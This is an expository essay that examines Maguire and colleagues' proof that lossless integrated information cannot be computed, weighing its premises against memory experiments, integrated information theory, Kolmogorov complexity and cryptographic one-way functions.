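# Maguire and colleagues' argument that consciousness cannot be computed

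## The argument and the ideas behind it

In *Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014), Maguire, Moser and colleagues start from the idea that consciousness is unitary, meaning that a mind fuses each new experience with everything it already remembers and loses nothing in doing so. They define this fusion mathematically and prove that no computable function achieves it. A computable function is one that some program, given unlimited time and memory, works out correctly for every input. They conclude that at least one of two common beliefs is false, either that people have a unitary consciousness or that computation can model what their brains do.

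The proof takes about a dozen lines. Nearly everything open to dispute lies in the definitions and assumptions that lead up to it.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

Phil Maguire and Philippe Moser were computer scientists at the National University of Ireland, Maynooth. Rebecca Maguire worked at the National College of Ireland in Dublin, and Virgil Griffith worked at the California Institute of Technology, where he had just proposed his own measure of integrated information.

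The ideas behind the argument predate the proof, and at first they supported the possibility of conscious machines. In *Consciousness is Data Compression*, Maguire and Maguire (2010) conjectured that being conscious is the same as compressing data, so that a system is conscious to the degree that it finds patterns in what it senses and remembers. A chair finds no patterns, and burning one of its legs leaves the other three unchanged, whereas a burn on a person's leg changes how the brain handles signals from the whole body and leaves a memory. They saw "no theoretical obstacle" to artificial consciousness, and wrote that toilet rolls would do if someone arranged them to replicate the compression that neurons carry out. They already used computability theory, but for a different purpose, arguing that no system can recognise from within itself which other systems are equivalent to it, so nobody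 could check a complete theory of consciousness against their own case.

The 2014 conference paper made machine consciousness look much less likely, at least for anyone who still accepts that consciousness is unitary. *Compressionism*, a 2015 conference paper co-written with Oisín Mulhall and Jessica Taylor, then at Stanford, gave that name to the whole family of theories that treat minds as compressors. Maguire and colleagues start from functionalism, the view that mental states depend only on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, and they hold that two systems carrying out the same compression are equally conscious. Yet they also cite the 2014 theorem as a reason to expect no breakthrough in neuroscience that explains how the brain compresses. The two positions are in slight tension but consistent, because a functionalist can hold that only the function matters and also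 that no program computes this particular function.

Maguire, Moser and Maguire restated the proof without Griffith in the last version, a journal article titled *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression* (2016). The new theorem rules out any integration that stays above some fixed positive level, however small, whereas the 2014 theorem rules out complete integration. The choice at the end also changes, and readers must now give up either integrated consciousness or the belief that "our language is strong enough to express consciousness objectively". That is a claim about the limits of description, which is quite different from the claim that computation cannot model a brain.

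### Integration in a candle factory

Maguire and colleagues take their notion of consciousness from integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. They explain this idea using the example of a factory that makes scented candles.

The factory buys an electronic smell detector to sort chocolate candles from lavender ones. When the detector flashes "chocolate", it distinguishes between two possibilities, which gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It may have reacted to only one molecule in the aroma. A person who smells chocolate distinguishes it from about 10,000 smells that humans can tell apart, which gives $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. Tononi concludes that an experience gets its content from the alternatives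 it excludes. For example, if everything were the same shade of red, calling something red would convey no information.

Now suppose the factory upgrades to a detector for a million smells. Each response carries nearly 20 bits, more than a person's, but the machine doesn't have the richer experience because it doesn't integrate that information. It looks each smell up in a database, and if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries, it would respond to chocolate exactly as before. The machine is therefore equivalent to a million separate detectors, each for one smell.

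Maguire and colleagues imagine a woman called Amy who has just smelled chocolate. The smell has affected many of her other memories, so a neurosurgeon would find it very hard to remove this one experience without disturbing the rest. By contrast, yesterday's footage is easy to delete from a video camera, because nothing the camera recorded today depends on it.

Tononi's test is to cut a system into parts. His example was a digital camera with a million light sensors that never interact, so chopping the camera into a million pieces would leave its function unchanged. The candle factory example uses a different test, which is to delete or edit a memory. Both tests reflect the idea that a whole can be more than a collection of pieces, but a system could pass one and fail the other, and the theorem concerns only editing.

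Maguire and colleagues work from Tononi's 2008 statement of IIT. A week after their preprint appeared, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced version 3.0 of the theory, with a new way of calculating its measure of integrated information, Φ (phi). The current version is IIT 4.0, from 2023. These revisions don't affect the theorem, since its proof uses none of the formulas for Φ, but they make it harder to present the theorem as a result about IIT.

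### The shortest description

To turn "hard to edit" into mathematics the authors need a measure of how much one thing helps to describe another. They take it from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s. Their running example is a sequence:

$$4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24, \dots$$

A sequence made by adding 1 to each odd prime in turn can be stored as a list or as that rule. The rule saves little space for the first eight terms. It saves far more for the first million, because the list runs to about seven million digits, while a program that goes through the odd primes and adds 1 needs only a few lines and a note of where to stop.

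The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $C(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. The conditional version, $C(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. It is small when $y is nearly the same as $x$, because the program only has to make a short correction, and about as large as $C(x)$ when $y$ is unrelated to $x$. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, which is negligible for long strings. At every length $n$, at least one string has no description shorter than itself, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ programs shorter than $n$ bits. Such strings have no pattern and count as random in this theory, and the proof uses one.

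Every string has a shortest program that produces it, but no general method finds that program. Trying every program shorter than the best one so far doesn't work, because some of them will run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can reliably tell which. Maguire and colleagues describe the result as a search that keeps getting closer, with no way to confirm that it has reached the shortest program. Even after a long time without improvement, a shorter program may still turn up.

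A short argument shows that no method, however clever, can compute $C(x)$ for every string. Suppose some program K did. A second program could then go through all strings in order, run K on each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program would consist of K and a few extra lines, well under a million bits in total. (If K is too long for that, a larger threshold works.) But by definition, no program that short can print a string that complex, so K cannot exist.

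The theorem uses $C$ to compare two encodings, and it applies to functions that need not compress anything. It is therefore different from the argument that the brain is not computable because it compresses perfectly and perfect compression is not computable. Maguire and colleagues do say something close to that argument in the 2015 paper, where they claim that the uncomputability of optimal compression guarantees that the problem of consciousness stays hard.

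Maguire and colleagues bring compression into a theory of mind mainly because of its role in prediction. The eight numbers above also fit a rule that starts at 4 and keeps adding 2, except that it adds 4 when the digits of the last number sum to 2, 5 or 8. Maguire and Maguire point out that this rule predicts 26 as the next term, while the rule about primes predicts 30. Most people would bet on 30, and Solomonoff's theory of induction supports that choice because it gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Someone who has found the short rule can continue the sequence, and it seems fair to say that they understand it. Chaitin summarizes this idea as "compression is comprehension". An animal that has to anticipate events does better the more regularity it finds in its experience, so, according to Maguire and colleagues, evolution has produced brains that are very good compressors.

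Maguire and colleagues also see compression as a way of binding information together. If the first bit of an ordinary text file is damaged, only that bit is in doubt. They argue that the same damage to a file compressed as far as possible puts the whole text in doubt, because every bit depends on the others for its meaning. This is how they connect compression to Tononi's idea of integration. The link between compression and prediction rests on well-established mathematics, but the claim that the same process amounts to consciousness is still the conjecture of 2010.

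### Three questions under one name

"Consciousness is not computable" could mean that nobody can calculate Φ for a given system, that no program can simulate what a conscious system does, or that a machine running such a simulation would not be conscious.

The theorem is about functions and would stand even if Φ were easy to calculate. The difficulty of calculating Φ is a problem for IIT. The calculation involves comparing the ways of cutting a system into parts. For a worm with 302 neurons, the number of ways is a 1 followed by 467 zeros, according to the neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. Comparing them all is hopeless in practice, but the number is finite, so a program with unlimited time would finish. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *Integrated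 information theory*. The formulas require the probability of a system's next state given only its present one, but brains, under the usual ways of modelling them, also depend on their past. Φ therefore has no definite value for a brain, and nobody has computed it for any real physical system.

If the step from a stimulus and a set of memories to a new brain state is an integrating function, the theorem implies that no program can simulate that step correctly for every input. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to digital consciousness by the level at which they apply. They put claims of this kind at the level of inputs and outputs, next to Roger Penrose's argument that mathematicians can grasp truths no formal system can derive. But the output of the function in the theorem is an encoded brain state, and a program might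 fail to reproduce that state while still reproducing everything the person says and does.

Whether the simulating machine would be conscious is a separate question. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue from IIT that computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". Φ depends on how the parts of a system physically act on one another, and running a simulation does not give the chips the causal structure of the brain they simulate. Oizumi and colleagues even describe unconscious systems, with signals running in one direction only, that do exactly what conscious ones do. Under IIT, then, two systems can compute the same function and differ completely in integration, whereas in the theorem integration is a property of the function itself, so any two systems that compute the same function have the same amount of it. Someone who fully accepts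 IIT can therefore think the theorem irrelevant to consciousness, but rejecting IIT is not enough to dismiss the theorem.

### The premises

The argument also uses edit difficulty, which the 2014 paper calls edit distance. It is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how little the encoding of one stimulus helps to describe the encoding of a similar one. Only step 4 below is a theorem, and the first three steps connect it to minds. Maguire and colleagues allow readers to reject the first step, so the conclusion is a choice between rejecting it and accepting that consciousness cannot be computed.

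1. Consciousness is unitary, which means that a conscious mind integrates information completely.
2. This integration is lossless: the mind destroys none of the information it combines.
3. Edit difficulty measures how far a lossless process integrates information.
4. No computable function integrates information in this sense.

Therefore either people lack unitary consciousness, or computation cannot model their brains.

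## Does the brain integrate information without losing any?

Maguire and colleagues argue for the second premise using an XOR gate, a circuit that takes in two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One input stands for a stimulus, the other for the brain's current state, and the output for the brain's new state. If the inputs are random, knowing only one doesn't help predict the output. All the information about the output is therefore synergy, which is information that the inputs give only together. Griffith had already used the gate as the standard example of integration.

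But this reduces two bits to one, so information is lost. A brain that combined each new experience with its memories in this way would destroy those memories. Maguire and colleagues accept that the brain may discard irrelevant detail from the senses, but they argue that memory must be "vastly non-lossy", because otherwise recalling a memory repeatedly would gradually degrade it.

### A circuit that keeps both bits

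The XOR gate loses information because it has only one output. A second output that repeats one of the inputs fixes this:

| Stimulus x | Memory y | XOR gate | Circuit with two outputs (x XOR y, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |

The four possible inputs now give four different outputs, so anyone can recover the inputs from the outputs. The second output bit is y, and applying XOR to the two output bits gives x. The first output bit still depends on both inputs, as before. Any computer can run this circuit, so computers don't have to destroy a memory to combine it with something new. The XOR argument only shows that a single gate is a bad model of memory.

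Whether the new circuit counts as integrated depends on the measure. The 2014 paper's Theorem 1 is about this. It splits what two inputs x and y tell us about an output z into redundancy $R$ (which each input gives by itself), synergy $S$, and the parts $U_x$ and $U_y$ that only one of the inputs gives. If $I(a:b)$ is the number of bits that knowing $a$ saves in describing $b$, then:

$$R+U_x = I(x:z), \qquad R+U_y = I(y:z), \qquad R+U_x+U_y+S = I(x,y:z)$$

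Subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves $S-R$ on the left. If the function is lossless, the output contains everything there is to know about the inputs, so the right-hand side becomes $C(x,y)-C(x)-C(y)$. This is minus the information that the inputs share, which gives the theorem:

$$S = R - I(x:y)$$

When the inputs share no information, synergy equals redundancy. Maguire and colleagues equate redundancy with data compression and conclude that, for lossless functions, integration and compression are the same.

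The theorem doesn't show that $R$ or $S$ is above zero. Take two independent random strings of $n$ bits each. The equations hold if $R=S=0$ and each string contributes $n$ bits of its own, but they also hold if $R=S=n$ and neither string contributes any. Joining the strings end to end is lossless, and nobody would call that integration. Zero seems the natural value for $R$ and $S$ here, since independent inputs have no common pattern for a compressor to exploit.

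Theorem 1 also assumes that a very short program can recover the inputs from the output, which is a stronger condition than the function being one-to-one. A function that achieves complete integration in the 2014 paper's sense can't meet this condition, because a short program that recovered one stimulus from its encoding would help describe the encoding of a similar stimulus. So Theorem 1, which ties integration to compression, doesn't cover the functions in the paper's final theorem.

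Theorem 2 rules out the most obvious definition of synergy for individual strings. Under that definition, two random strings joined end to end have a synergy of half their combined length. The proof uses a program that contains the XOR of the two strings. Given either string, the program can compute the other, so it needs only half as many bits as the joined string. The definition wrongly counts this saving as integration, so Maguire and colleagues abandon synergy and define edit difficulty instead.

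### Lossless circuits under different measures

Griffith has since returned to the subject. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, compares measures of integration on 18 tiny deterministic systems, each with two nodes that update according to simple rules. A KEEP node keeps its own state, a GET node copies the other node, and an XOR node switches on if the two states differ. XOR-KEEP is the circuit with two outputs from the table above. These are the results for five of the systems, in bits averaged over each system's states, where the 2014 and 2023 columns give only the part of IIT's measure that looks at causes:

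| System | Information preserved | Synergy | IIT 2008 | IIT 2014 | IIT 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP-KEEP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GET-GET | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| XOR-KEEP | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR-GET | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| XOR-XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four systems are the only lossless ones among the 18, and all four have zero synergy. Eight systems have some synergy, and all of them lose information. A lossless system cannot have synergy because its output determines each input, so each input's information is present separately and the pair adds nothing. Maguire and colleagues are therefore right that integration requires loss if integration means synergy.

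Tononi's 2008 measure, from the version of IIT that Maguire and colleagues use, gives GET-GET and XOR-GET 2 bits each, the most it can give a system of this size, and gives XOR-KEEP 1 bit. The 2014 paper's claim that earlier measures of integrated information depend on loss is true of Griffith's but not of Tononi's. Anyone who accepts the 2008 measure therefore already has examples of lossless integration that a computer can carry out.

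Griffith thinks that IIT is wrong about GET-GET. Griffith doubts that two identical hemispheres that only copy their states back and forth would have a single experience, because the information never comes together in one place. That seems reasonable, but XOR-GET is harder to dismiss. One of its nodes combines both states, and the system has zero synergy only because the other node preserves the information needed to separate them again.

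IIT's latest measure, a cause measure that IIT researchers proposed in 2025, doesn't support either side. According to Griffith, it is zero by design for every deterministic system, whether or not the system loses information. Griffith sees no theoretical reason to exclude such systems from consciousness.

### What recall does to memories

The other argument for losslessness, which HuffPost's *Sentient Robots Might Be Mathematically Impossible, In Boost To Humanity's Ego* attributes to Maguire, is that memories in a lossy brain would erode every time someone recalled them, and we don't observe this. An obvious objection is that human memories do change with use, which is one reason police take witness statements soon after a crime.

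Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, measured the effect. They taught 12 people the positions of 180 objects on a screen, until each person could place every object within 3.9 cm of its position twice in a row. The next day the participants placed 120 of the objects from memory, with no feedback. On the third day they placed all 180. The 120 objects they had also placed the day before ended up an average of 4.92 cm from the studied position, but 3.59 cm from where the same person had put them the day before. About 69% were closer to the previous day's answer than to the correct one.

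*Brief targeted memory reactivation during the awake state enhances memory stability* reports a similar result. For every participant, the position they recalled soon after learning predicted their later answers better than the position they had studied. Over two rounds of delayed testing, their answers also drifted further from the studied position, but no further from the one they had first recalled.

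Recall changes memories, but it also has benefits. Bridge and Paller's participants were more accurate on the 120 objects than on another 30 that they hadn't seen on the second day. In *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition*, people who repeatedly recalled events from their own lives did so faster, more consistently and in more detail, although the consistency may partly come from settling on a way of telling the story.

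None of this proves that the brain loses information. Bridge and Paller couldn't tell whether recall had changed the original memory or added a second one alongside it, and a brain that adds a memory needn't lose anything. They also couldn't rule out that the original had already faded by the second day. Tests of what people can recall don't show what is still physically present in their brains, since a lossless process could leave information there in a form nobody can retrieve. This makes the premise hard to refute, but for the same reason the everyday stability of memory, which is the evidence Maguire and colleagues offer, does very little to support it.

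If anything, the experiments suggest that the brain loses some accuracy when it fuses new information with old. This supports the first premise, that the mind integrates its experiences, but counts against the second, that this integration loses no information.

### Deciding what to forget

In 2016 Maguire and colleagues responded to a related objection, that people forget a great deal and remember the gist of a text much better than its wording. They called this irrelevant because anything that compresses by discarding information must first separate the signal from the noise, which they argued requires lossless compression. They quoted Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who offers a cash prize for compressing Wikipedia text, as writing that "lossless compression is still the right way to go".

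The ideal way to separate pattern from noise is to find the shortest complete description of the data and see which part of it describes a pattern, but a system can do the job well enough without finding that description. The JPEG image format, for example, discards fine detail using fixed rules suited to human vision. Evolution could have given brains similar rules.

The eye also loses information before the brain can judge what matters. It has three types of colour receptor, and physically different mixtures of light look identical if they have the same effect on each type. This is why a screen can show yellow using only red and green light.

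Even if the brain first found a perfect lossless description of an experience, it would still throw part of that description away. The whole process from experience to stored memory would then be many-to-one, and the theorem as stated covers only one-to-one functions.

Maguire and colleagues could claim instead that the brain filters its input and then never loses anything it has stored. This fits what they concede about sensory detail and is probably the best version of the premise. But stable memories don't require it. A photo can stay unchanged on a phone for years, even though the phone discarded much of the sensor's data when saving it. Filling gaps from general knowledge would also make a lossy memory more useful than it sounds. Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, had 60 people explore a virtual environment in which some objects were in odd places.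 When participants later recalled the positions of objects that hadn't mattered for their task, their answers were biased towards the places where such objects usually belong.

"Vastly non-lossy" is also weaker than lossless. A brain that loses one bit in a million has excellent memory, but the function it carries out isn't one-to-one. Anyone who allows even a little loss needs a new reason to think computers can't integrate information, because an XOR gate loses information when it integrates its inputs, and it is computable.

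### Editing one memory at a time

Maguire and colleagues' argument also requires memories to be so intertwined that nobody can change one without affecting the rest. In the case of Amy, the woman who smelled chocolate, they write that changing the slightest detail "requires the contents of her brain to be completely reconstructed". Experiments on mice suggest that at least simple memories can be changed individually.

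In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues gave mice a false memory. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, from the same laboratory, explains the method. While mice explored a box, the researchers labelled the active cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with a protein that makes cells respond to light. They then shocked the mice in a second box while using light to reactivate the labelled cells. Back in the first box, where they had never been shocked, the mice froze in fear more than usual. They froze little in a new, third box, so they hadn't just become afraid of boxes in general.

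Maguire and colleagues discuss this experiment in their 2016 paper and say that the key question is how specific the edit is, since hitting someone over the head with a hammer also "edits" what they know. Their test is whether someone could change your mind about the colour of your toothbrush, say from blue to green, without changing anything else you know. They write that if people's memories could be edited at will to any level of detail, the human mind would be no different from an artificial smell detector. This is a real concession because it makes part of their theory depend on what neuroscientists find.

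The closest experiment so far is probably one by Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*. They taught mice to fear two different tones. According to the JST (2018), the Japanese agency that funded the work, the two lessons were five hours apart so that the memories would share neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The researchers then used light to remove one memory by weakening only the synapses (the connections between neurons) that belonged to it. The mice stopped responding to that tone but still froze when they heard the other, even though the two memories were linked and stored in the same cells.

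Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. The review *Engram neurons* describes studies in which researchers destroyed or silenced the cells that held one memory, and the animals could no longer recall it but could still learn new things. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, mice learned that each of two tones predicted a sugary reward half the time. The researchers then used retrospective extinction, a new training procedure, on one tone and ordinary extinction on the other. They report that retrospective extinction erased the original memory without targeting individual synapses.

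In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) changed the activity of a single gene in the cells that held a fear memory. Turning the gene down around the time of learning made nine mice freeze less than nine control mice. The technique could also strengthen a memory, and it could weaken or strengthen one even when the researchers waited until four days after the lesson. The mice learned only one fear task, so the study shows how precisely researchers can adjust a memory's strength, but not whether other memories survive unchanged.

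These experiments are still far from passing the toothbrush test. The researchers changed how strongly mice react to a tone or a box and checked for side effects on only a few other behaviours, whereas a person's belief about a toothbrush connects to a great many other beliefs. Maguire and colleagues also allow that the brain processes some signals locally before integrating them, so they could say that a learned fear of a tone is never integrated. That reply is less convincing for the false memory of the box, which involved the hippocampus. Maguire and colleagues' formal definition also compares two encodings of similar stimuli, and a mouse that no longer fears a tone isn't necessarily in the brain state it would have reached if it had heard a slightly different tone.

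## Edit difficulty and the proof

The difficulty of changing a single memory depends partly on the surgeon's tools. A theorem needs a measure that is independent of them, so Maguire and colleagues consider how much information the surgeon would need. The edit is easy if the patient's present brain state already supplies nearly all the information needed to specify the edited one, and as hard as it can be if the surgeon would have to specify the new state more or less from scratch.

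### From a compressed file to a formula

Maguire and colleagues use a compressed Wikipedia page as their model of edit difficulty. In a plain text file, the first word occupies the first few bytes and anyone can overwrite it. In a file compressed as far as possible, no set of bits corresponds only to the first word. They write that you have to understand the compression to find out how the word affected the file, and that there are "no shortcuts". They think a neurosurgeon trying to turn Amy's memory of chocolate into one of lavender would face the same problem.

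Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, use a similar example and point out that it works only for files that contain patterns. A compressor can't shorten a file of pure noise, so the compressed copy is effectively the original and just as easy to edit.

To state the measure, let $z$ be a raw stimulus and $f(z)$ its encoding. The edit difficulty of $f$ at $z$ is

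$$\mathrm{ed}_f(z)=\min_{z'}\ \frac{C(f(z)\mid f(z'))}{C(f(z))}$$

where $z'$ ranges over all strings similar to $z$ but different from it. The denominator is the number of bits needed to describe the encoding from scratch, and the numerator is the number still needed by someone who already has the encoding of $z'$. A ratio near 1 means that the other encoding is useless. For a digital camera the ratio is close to 0, because changing a detail of the scene changes only a few bits of the file.

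"Similar" here means that $C(z\mid z') \le \log_2|z|$, where $|z|$ is the length of $z$ in bits. For a stimulus of a million bits, this requires a program of at most about 20 bits that turns $z'$ into $z$. Similarity in this sense has little to do with resemblance. If the images are large enough, a photo and its negative are similar, although every pixel differs.

The formula also goes from the edited encoding to the original, whereas a surgeon starts with the original. *On the computational power of C-random strings* (2024) states the standard result, called symmetry of information, that two strings contain the same amount of information about each other, up to a small error. The direction therefore makes little difference if the two encodings are about equally complex.

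The 2014 paper calls a lossless function integrating if, for any two different inputs,

$$C(f(z')\mid f(z)) \ \ge\ C(f(z')) - C(z'\mid z)$$

Knowing one encoding shortens the description of the other by at most the number of bits needed to turn the first input into the second. If the inputs differ by one flipped bit, it can save almost nothing. The 2016 paper uses a much weaker condition, under which a lossless function is integrating if its edit difficulty is at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ for every input. A function that scored 0.001 everywhere would qualify.

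### Decode, flip a bit, encode again

The 2014 proof assumes that some program computes an integrating function $f$ and derives a contradiction. Take a random, and so incompressible, string $z$ of $n$ bits, and let $z'$ be the same string with its first bit flipped. Someone who has only $f(z)$ can produce $f(z')$ as follows:

1. Run the program for $f$ on every possible input in turn until the output equals $f(z)$. Because $f$ is lossless, the input that gave this output must be $z$.
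2. Flip the first bit of $z$ to get $z'$.
3. Run the program for $f$ on $z'$.

These instructions consist of the program for $f$ and a few extra lines. Their length of $c$ bits is the same for every $z$, however long, so $C(f(z')\mid f(z)) \le c$. But $f(z')$ by itself takes about $n$ bits to describe, because the search in step 1 would recover $z'$ from it, and $z'$ is as random as $z$. Since $f$ is integrating, knowing $f(z)$ should shorten that description by almost nothing, so $C(f(z')\mid f(z))$ should also be about $n$. For large enough $n$, this contradicts the upper bound of $c$.

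If the instructions take 10,000 bits, the edit difficulty is at most about 0.01 for a random input of a million bits and at most about 0.00001 for one of a billion bits. As the input grows, the edit difficulty falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, which is why the weaker definition of 2016 doesn't help.

Maguire and colleagues also extend the 2016 theorem to programs that never halt on some inputs. With such a program, the original recipe's search could get stuck on an input on which the program runs forever, and flipping a bit could produce another such input. The new recipe therefore runs the program on many inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and lists the inputs in the order in which the program halts on them. Instead of flipping a bit, it uses the next input on this list. A fixed set of instructions leads from each input to the next, so consecutive inputs count as similar if they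 are long enough, even if they look nothing alike. The program must halt on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise the list would end before the encodings became complex enough to give a contradiction.

Both proofs are correct, so the fourth premise holds. The method also works for functions that lose a little information, which neither paper mentions. If up to 1,024 inputs share an output, the search finds up to that many candidates, and 10 more bits of instructions can identify the right one. A computable function that loses one bit in a million therefore has an edit difficulty of at most about one in a million for long random inputs. This partly repairs the second premise, because the argument would work almost as well with a nearly lossless brain as with a perfectly lossless one. It doesn't help if the brain discards a large share of what it combines, as an XOR gate does.

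### Spread out but easy to edit

The third premise, that edit difficulty measures integration, is much more doubtful. An encoding can depend on all of its input and still be easy to edit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, used a family of encodings like this, called Vandermonde maps, to criticise IIT. A tiny one turns two numbers $(a,b)$ into $(a+b,\ a+2b)$ modulo 5, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5:

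$$(3,4)\ \mapsto\ (3+4,\ 3+2\times 4) = (7,11) \equiv (2,1)$$

$$(0,4)\ \mapsto\ (0+4,\ 0+2\times 4) = (4,8) \equiv (4,3)$$

Changing the first input from 3 to 0 changes both outputs, and neither output stores the first input by itself. But two subtractions recover both inputs. Subtracting the first output from the second gives $b = 1-2 = -1 \equiv 4$, and subtracting $b$ from the first output gives $a = 2-4 = -2 \equiv 3$. We can then replace the 3 with a 0 and encode again. In this case we can also skip the decoding, since lowering $a$ by 3 lowers both outputs by 3. The same few lines of instructions work for maps with thousands of numbers, so edit difficulty approaches zero as the maps grow.

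Aaronson used large maps of this kind to show that very simple computations can have a high Φ. With $n$ numbers and a large enough prime in place of 5, every division of the system into two groups leaves each group's outputs depending as much as possible on the other group's inputs. All the divisions then tie in Tononi's formula, which doesn't specify how to break ties, so Aaronson switched to a variant that repeats half of the outputs. That variant has a Φ equal to half of the system's information content. It isn't lossless, so it falls outside Maguire and colleagues' definition, though the original map is lossless. With around $10^{14}$ numbers, the variant's Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain, even though it only evaluates a polynomial, much as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

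In a comment under a later post, *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, Aaronson reports that Tononi replied that a Vandermonde matrix is a mathematical abstraction with no Φ, and that only physical circuits for applying it have Φ. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson says Tononi also accepted that a large square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. These positions are consistent, but they mean that Φ and edit difficulty can conflict, since a suitable circuit for a large Vandermonde map could have a very high Φ while the function it computes has almost no edit difficulty.

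Another commenter under the later post objected that if every bit depended on every other, a cosmic ray hitting one neuron would cause a complete collapse of consciousness. That would be a serious problem for a brain that worked like a fully compressed file, but information can be spread widely without being fragile. Adding a third output, $a+3b$, to the small map turns $(3,4)$ into $(2,1,0)$, and any two of these three numbers are enough to recover the input. A brain that stored memories this way could survive damage, and a surgeon might find no single place where a memory was stored, but the brain's edit difficulty would still be low.

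### Short instructions that take forever

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, regardless of how long it takes to run. If $z$ has 1,000 bits, step 1 of the proof may need $2^{1000}$ trials, or about $10^{301}$. No surgeon or computer could finish that many, but the edit counts as easy under the theorem because the instructions are short. This makes the measure a poor match for the neurosurgeon example, which was about practical difficulty. It also undermines the 2016 paper's claim that as soon as we understand how information is combined, we gain the ability to reverse the process, because we would gain that ability only in a sense that may have no practical use.

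An obvious repair is to count only programs that finish within a set time, which gives time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Under this measure, some computable functions could have high edit difficulty, and the natural candidates are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded complexity is hard to compute for a small but significant share of strings. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) describes their existence as a widely believed assumption.

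A function that is hard to invert can still be easy to edit. One such function turns $x$ into $2^x$ modulo a large prime. For suitable primes with thousands of digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover $x$ in a reasonable time. But anyone can change $x$ to $x+1$ by doubling the output modulo the prime, without learning $x$. Modulo 11, for example, the output for 3 is 8. Doubling it gives 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11, and 5 is the output for 4.

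The function must also be non-malleable, a property that Boldyreva, Cash and colleagues study in *Foundations of Non-Malleable Hash and One-Way Functions*. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2016) give a version in *Non-Malleable Functions and Their Applications* that requires it to be hard for someone who sees $f(x)$ for a random $x$ to produce the output for an $x$ modified in any of a specified class of ways. This requirement is very close to what Maguire and colleagues want from a conscious brain, and ordinary computers can run the functions that cryptographers propose.

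The usual security guarantees are too weak to give a high edit difficulty, because an attacker could guess a short editing program. A random guess at a $k$-bit program is right about once in $2^k$ tries, so the guarantee has to make success rarer than that. Suppose $f$ turns 1,000-bit inputs into 1,000-bit outputs, and no fast attack succeeds more than once in $2^{500}$ tries. Then the time-bounded edit difficulty would be about one half or more for nearly all inputs. Maguire and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but it follows from their formula and a strong enough cryptographic assumption. A time limit would also make the direction of the formula matter, since *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof that symmetry of information fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

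The commenter who raised the cosmic ray objection also connected the 2014 paper with the all-or-nothing transform, which Griffith mentioned in a letter to Aaronson. The transform scrambles a message so that nobody can read any part of it without all of the scrambled blocks. This resembles the unity that Maguire and colleagues describe, but anyone with all the blocks can quickly unscramble them, edit the message and scramble it again, so the edit difficulty is low even with a time limit.

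### A table that fits on a memory stick

The proof also relies on inputs having no maximum length. In a forum thread titled *Sentient Robots Not Possible According To Math Proof*, one commenter objected that Maguire and colleagues had modelled "an infinite memory system". This is nearly right, because although each input is finite, the contradiction appears only when inputs become long compared with the instructions, which include the whole program for $f$.

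For a machine with a limited range of inputs, that program may be longer than any encoding it produces. Take a table that lists a random 1,000-bit string for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible 20-bit inputs. The table fills 131 megabytes, and any computer can look up an entry. It is almost certainly lossless, since the chance that any two entries match is negligible, but knowing one entry barely helps in describing another. There are about $2^{40}$ ordered pairs of entries, so even the best pair should save only about 40 bits out of 1,000, and the edit difficulty is about 0.95 or higher for every pair. The recipe from the proof still works, but it has to include the table, which adds over a billion bits to the program and saves fewer than a thousand.

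This example isn't in either paper, but it follows from the definition. So Maguire and colleagues' statement that no computable function can integrate information "to even the slightest degree" is true only of functions with infinitely many inputs.

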